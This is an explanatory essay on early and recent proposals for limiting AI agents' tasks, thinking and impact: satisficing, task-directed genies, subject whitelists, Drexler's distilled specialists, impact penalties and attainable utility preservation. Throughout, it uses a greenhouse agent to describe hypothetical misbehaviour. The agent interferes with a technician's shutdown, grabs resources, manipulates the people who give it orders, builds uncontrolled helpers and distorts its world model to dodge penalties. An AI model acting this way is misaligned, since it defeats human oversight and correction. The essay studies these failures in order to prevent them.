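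Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, also states that a controller has perfect control over a system if and only if the state it produces is statistically independent of every outside source of noise. For the greenhouse agent, these sources include the weather, the grid and a technician who might switch off the lamps. If the agent controlled the crop perfectly, nothing the technician decided could affect the harvest.

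## Early proposals to limit an AI's task, thinking or impact

An agent that maximises expected utility will use any leak that brings it a gain, however small. A local goal limits only what the agent cares about. A designer can also limit how much the agent tries to do, what it thinks about, or how far it changes the world. Researchers developed all three kinds of proposal in the 2010s, mostly for systems far more capable than any that existed then.

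### Tasks that more effort cannot improve

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because more effort always brings more paperclips. The greenhouse agent's goal is bounded in space and time, but it is not a task either, because more light or more computing can often add a few grams to the crop.

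Capping an AI's utility doesn't stop it from doing more than its task needs. Arbital's example is the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. The broomstick can never be certain that the cauldron is full, since its cameras or memory might be faulty. Each extra bucket makes success slightly more likely, so a broomstick that maximises expected utility keeps pouring.

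The same happens in the greenhouse if the agent's utility is 1 for a crop of at least 95 kg and 0 for anything less. Calling the grid operator raises the chance of success from 90% to 99%. A backup generator that works nine times out of ten would raise it to 99.9%, and a second to 99.99%. Each further generator would add less than the one before, but would still raise the chance of success.

Arbital therefore suggests changing the decision rule. The new agent, called a satisficer, accepts any policy that reaches the target with, say, 95% probability, and looks no further. In the greenhouse it wouldn't need generators, because the call alone gives 99%. It would still need to make the call, because without it the probability is only 90%. If the designer lowered the threshold to 90%, the agent could leave the operator alone.

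A bounded task has a stopping point that a local goal lacks, but the agent still has a reason to do whatever gets it past the threshold. Suppose the technician has a 10% chance of shutting the agent down on day 20, which would leave only 60 kg of crop. Even with the call, the chance of success is then 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. No plan that leaves the technician alone reaches 95%, so the agent has to interfere or give up.

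The rule doesn't forbid excess either. A satisficer may buy ten generators, since that plan is also good enough. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, adds that it may rewrite itself as a maximiser, because that would be good enough too. He wanted "mild optimisation" instead, in which an AI does the job fairly well, stops, and doesn't approve of building other agents that try harder. He listed mild optimisation as an open problem.

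Bounding the overall goal is also not enough if some part of the AI has an unbounded goal. Arbital's example is a subprocess that improves memory efficiency as far as possible. In the greenhouse, the unbounded part could be a search for the best possible lighting schedule, which would benefit from rented computers even if the agent needed only 95 kg.

Yudkowsky later spelled out this demand in a list of principles for a work of fiction. According to his post *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, the principles describe a bounded system built to carry out a single task, or class of tasks, without destroying the world. The system limits how many times it repeats any step. It lists ten members of a category instead of all of them, and it stops searching for a strategy when it finds one or after five minutes. It also settles for adequate solutions, because a solution that is extreme in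 one respect tends to be extreme in others and is more likely to break something.

### An AI that waits for orders

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle a very wide range of problems. A task-directed AGI carries out a series of human orders, each limited in scope. Bostrom calls such a system a genie. *Superintelligence 15*, from an online reading guide to his book, lists genies alongside tools, oracles (which only answer questions) and sovereigns (which pursue long-term goals on their own initiative).

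A genie might be safer than a sovereign because it can ask its users what they mean, before and during the work. It also doesn't need to be as powerful as possible. Explaining "cure cancer without harming the patients" to a machine, though hard, may be easier than explaining everything people value. Arbital describes the improvement as a possible step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The main disadvantage is that whoever gives the orders gains great power and may be tempted to misuse it.

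In the comments, Christiano objected that a genie needs people for every medium-term or long-term decision, which would quickly become impractical. He proposed an AI that usually predicts what order its user would give and only occasionally asks. He argued that this AI would fail catastrophically only if it predicted badly or if the genie would have failed too. Yudkowsky thought predicting people that well would be much harder than getting a cautious genie to make a burrito when the genie doesn't understand what people would think of the long-term effects. They disagreed partly about which errors matter, since Christiano expected most wrong predictions to cause ordinary mistakes rather than the pursuit of some alien goal.

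Orders suit local goals because each order can have its own region and time horizon. But if the AI cares how it performs across several orders, it has a reason to influence the people who give them. Arbital notes that an AI penalised for its effects on the world might steer its programmers towards tasks with smaller effects. A greenhouse agent that cared about next month's result could likewise persuade the technician to choose an easier crop.

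A task also has to be worth doing. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* poses the open problem of finding a task that a limited AI could do safely and that would make real progress toward good outcomes from advanced AI. For example, an oracle that only reports whether statements are provable might be fairly safe, but it isn't obvious how much it would help.

### Limiting what the agent thinks about

Yudkowsky reasons in *Limited AGI* that a system with limited tasks may need only limited powers. Designers could then leave out a dangerous search, which is more reliable than running it and hoping for a harmless answer. For example, an agent that never thinks about telephones can't plan a call to the grid operator.

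His fictional list develops this into a whitelist of subjects. The system learns only what it needs for its task and thinks about separate subjects separately. For example, it shouldn't reason about its operators while it designs a molecular tool. Another principle forbids it to model other minds in enough detail to predict them. A whitelist is safer than a list of forbidden subjects because it also excludes subjects that nobody thought to forbid.

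Suppose the greenhouse agent may think only about plants, soil, water and lamps. The causal path through the grid operator still exists, and using it would still add 7.2 kg to the expected crop, but the agent can't plan to use it. It also can't work out which pattern of lamps would signal to the technician. Limiting what the agent thinks about protects against leaks the designer has overlooked, which a local goal can't do, but only if using those leaks takes forbidden knowledge. An agent could still find a leak by trial and error, which needs no such knowledge, as Thompson's evolved circuits showed.

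The agent would still gain from the laboratory's soil record and from more computing power, even if its whitelist includes neither laboratories nor computers. Removing one of these incentives would leave the other. This illustrates the first of Yudkowsky's two objections, that gaining ability helps with so many goals that designers would have to remove the drive for it "all over the place".

The other objection is that skills in one domain often derive from general ones. An AGI has no separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so a designer can't simply weaken one without the other. In the greenhouse, planning a month of watering around likely power cuts may take much the same ability as planning a month of phone calls.

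*Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* describes a way to limit thinking without dividing it by subject. The AI loses a little utility for every bit that flips in the system, and this penalty rises steeply as it does more processing. Even a constant penalty would limit the search in the greenhouse example, where one lighting schedule in a thousand yields 100 kg and the rest yield 80 kg. Trying the first schedule is worth 20 g on average, and each later one is worth slightly less, because the agent may already have found an excellent schedule. If the penalty for each trial is equivalent to 1 g, the agent does best to stop after about 3,000. But like a penalty on metered energy, a penalty that covers only the agent's own computer gives it a reason to rent another one.

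### Drexler's specialised problem-solvers

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed restricting an AI's knowledge rather than its skills. He assumed that AI systems can already improve themselves rapidly, that nobody understands their inner workings, and that economic pressure ensures people will use them anyway.

His first step is to have such a system produce the smallest AI that can still learn a wide range of subjects. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly one can specify something. A compact learner would leave out most facts about the world, because they take up space and are easy to teach later. Chinese vocabulary, for example, can't be worked out from general principles, so storing it would make the learner larger. The learner would also leave out detailed plans for acting in the outside world, since they depend on many such facts.

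People would then teach separate copies of this learner one subject each, from material they had checked. They could compress each specialist again to remove its ability to learn. They could also restart it from the same saved state for each task, so that it wouldn't accumulate information between tasks.

Narrow specialists are of little use alone, so Drexler would combine them. In his design for an engineering system, one specialist talks and exchanges sketches with the users. Another turns the result into a formal physical description. Further specialists generate designs and test them in simulation, and a curator stores the good ones in a catalogue. The specialists that do the engineering don't need to know anything about the users.

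Drexler's approach partly answers Yudkowsky's point about general skills. It keeps the general ability to learn but controls what that ability is applied to, so it doesn't have to separate one skill from another. In the greenhouse example, a specialist could know a lot about photosynthesis without having learned that people operate the power grid.

But a superhuman learner might infer a lot from a little, and Drexler concedes that how much it could infer can be extraordinarily hard to judge. It can also learn from its tasks. The greenhouse specialist could learn from a month of voltage readings when the grid is weak and how quickly someone repairs it. Drexler also acknowledges that no sharp line separates the reasoning used in circuit design from strategic planning, and that safe components can form a dangerous system. He therefore presents the techniques as ways to reduce risk while people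 look for better solutions. They don't change the greenhouse agent's incentives, but they make the agent less likely to know how to act on them.

### Penalising changes to the world

None of these limits gives an agent a reason to leave the outside alone. An impact penalty does. Bostrom's domesticity already pointed this way, and Armstrong tried to turn the idea into mathematics. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the utility function

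U = u − μR

where u is its ordinary goal, R measures its impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. The goal u has a maximum, so that no achievement can outweigh an enormous impact.

To measure R, they compare the world with one in which the AI never ran. They suggest making this alternative a real possibility by sending the AI's start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They then describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that running the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. The AI uses its own estimates, so nobody has to measure these quantities.

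Other versions measure the AI's impact on a particular region of spacetime. One uses a slice of the future about 50 years ahead and measures how much data from it an ideal observer would need to tell whether the AI had ever run. The less impact the AI has had, the more data the observer needs.

Suppose the only quantity on the greenhouse agent's list is whether the street lights stay on. Calling the operator raises the probability that they do from 0.90 to 0.99, so R is 0.09. The call is worth 7.2 kg, so the agent will make it if μ is below 80 kg but not if μ is above that. A local goal alone leaves the lights out of the calculation.

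This makes the agent's utility depend on the outside, so its goal is no longer scope-local. The agent now has a reason to control outside events, to keep them as they would have been without it. In 2012, Yudkowsky made this criticism of an earlier version. He expected the AI to use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its accidental effects and force the world back onto its original path.

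Christiano replied that the AI can always do nothing. If u lies between 0 and 1 and inaction carries no penalty, the AI will never accept a penalty greater than 1, because it would do better by staying idle. So the penalty only needs to be above 1 for massive nanotechnology and small for some useful action. Yudkowsky doubted that even an idle AI would have no impact, which led to their argument about butterfly effects. Christiano's reply works only if R measures the nanotechnology as a large change, and R might be small for a campaign that returned every quantity on the list to its expected value. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that using billions of quantities would make this too difficult, and that the penalty would stop the AI before it became powerful enough to try.

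A penalty can also undo the protection that a time horizon provides. If R covers events after day 30, people eating the greenhouse crop counts as an impact, which the agent could reduce by making the crop rot before anyone collects it. In an example from Arbital, an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate unchanged.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the effects people want from the limit on impact. For instance, two AIs could aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, with one calculating the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each assumes that the other is switched off, so each expects the laser to miss and its own answer to have little impact. Because both are actually running, the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can see that the other is running.

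Choosing μ is difficult even when the measure is good. A designer could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single reduction might take the AI from doing nothing to being dangerous, with no safe range in between.

### Penalties on what the agent could do

Later researchers tried to measure impact by changes in ability. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* explains the reasoning. Nobody can write down everything people care about, but if the agent's ability to achieve many other goals stays the same, its ability to achieve what people really want probably does too. The penalty for an action a, compared with doing nothing (∅), is proportional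 to

Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(∅)

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at the i-th extra goal afterwards.

For the greenhouse agent, the extra goals might be playing chess and proving theorems. Suppose it could score 10 points at each with its own computer, but 15 and 20 with a rented one. The fraction is then (5 + 10)/20 = 0.75. If the designer multiplies this by 10 kg, the penalty for renting is 7.5 kg, which is more than the 4.65 kg the agent would gain. This penalty is a useful addition to a local goal because it penalizes the agent for acquiring outside resources, whatever it would do with them.

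A related measure, relative reachability, penalises an agent for making it harder to reach other states of the world, and so discourages irreversible changes. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review both methods and show that much depends on the baseline for comparison. Each of the three main choices can go wrong, as the greenhouse illustrates:

| Baseline | How it could go wrong in the greenhouse |
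| --- | --- |
| The world as it was when the agent started | The agent has a reason to stop the neighbours from building anything new |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent has a reason to undo its own useful work |
| The world if the agent stops acting now | Inaction may itself do harm, as when nobody else is there to water the plants |

Armstrong also identified a loophole in penalties on ability. They apply only to what the agent itself can do, so it may be able to build a powerful helper that it doesn't control without appearing to gain power. Naiff and Goel add that it might persuade a person to act on its behalf. A reachability penalty also lets a sufficiently powerful agent change a great deal, as long as it keeps the ability to change it back.

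They also point out that the agent estimates its impact with its own model of the world, so it could gain by altering the model to make harmful plans seem harmless. They consider this incentive even stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a distorted model would leave the agent free to pursue its real goal.

### What became of these ideas

AI development has moved away from Drexler's small specialists. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that building more powerful agents is a core focus for developers, and its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), finds that agents are rapidly becoming more powerful and common. The general-purpose agents described in *AI Agent Systems* (2026) use one shared core for coding, web browsing and office work, and add tools and memory as needed.

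Narrow systems therefore don't seem to have kept pace with general ones in work that crosses many subjects. The evidence for this is only indirect, since developers may also prefer generalists to avoid having to coordinate many specialists. Narrow systems remain common in some fields. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions medicine, science and autonomous driving, and suggests that narrow agents might be safe if their limited abilities make loss of control unlikely enough. Like Drexler, it proposes training them on restricted data or distilling them from a general model. It also warns that several narrow systems might collude.

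Many agents that look specialised today are limited in their tasks but not in their thinking. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates domain-specific agents from general-purpose ones by the range of tasks they support, but both kinds rely on language models. A greenhouse agent of this type might have tools only for lamps and water, while its language model still contains knowledge of how power grids work and how to persuade people.

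Restricting what an agent learns would also make it less useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discusses two common ways to keep a trained system from exploiting a faulty goal, which are holding it close to an earlier version of itself and stopping its training early. Both in effect limit how much the system learns about its environment, which reduces the risk it poses as well as the value it can produce.

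*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) still pursues the idea of limiting how much an agent tries to do. It proposes measuring how persistently an agent pursues goals and how independently it operates. Under this proposal, which still needs testing, regulators could then set limits for particular domains, with hard ceilings where the risk is to society as a whole.

In practice, designers more often restrict an agent's tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes safeguards that grant each use of a tool only the permissions it needs, or that block actions that are hard to reverse. A widely used standard lets providers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advisory. Restricting tools can directly help with causal locality. For example, taking away the greenhouse agent's telephone removes the causal path that runs from its decision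 through a call to the operator. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found documentation of an isolated environment for only 9 of 30 deployed agents, and 25 of the 30 disclosed no internal safety results.

Researchers have revived impact penalties in forms suited to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation. It replaces the extra goals with scores from several overseers and adjusts the strength of the penalty as the agent works.

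*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a simpler penalty on agents that do each other favours, sometimes harming a team that isn't present. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm in requests designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic feedback about errors that their earlier changes had caused seemed to help agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways. Both methods depend on someone recognising the harm, which is much easier for a team's broken code than for the world outside a greenhouse.
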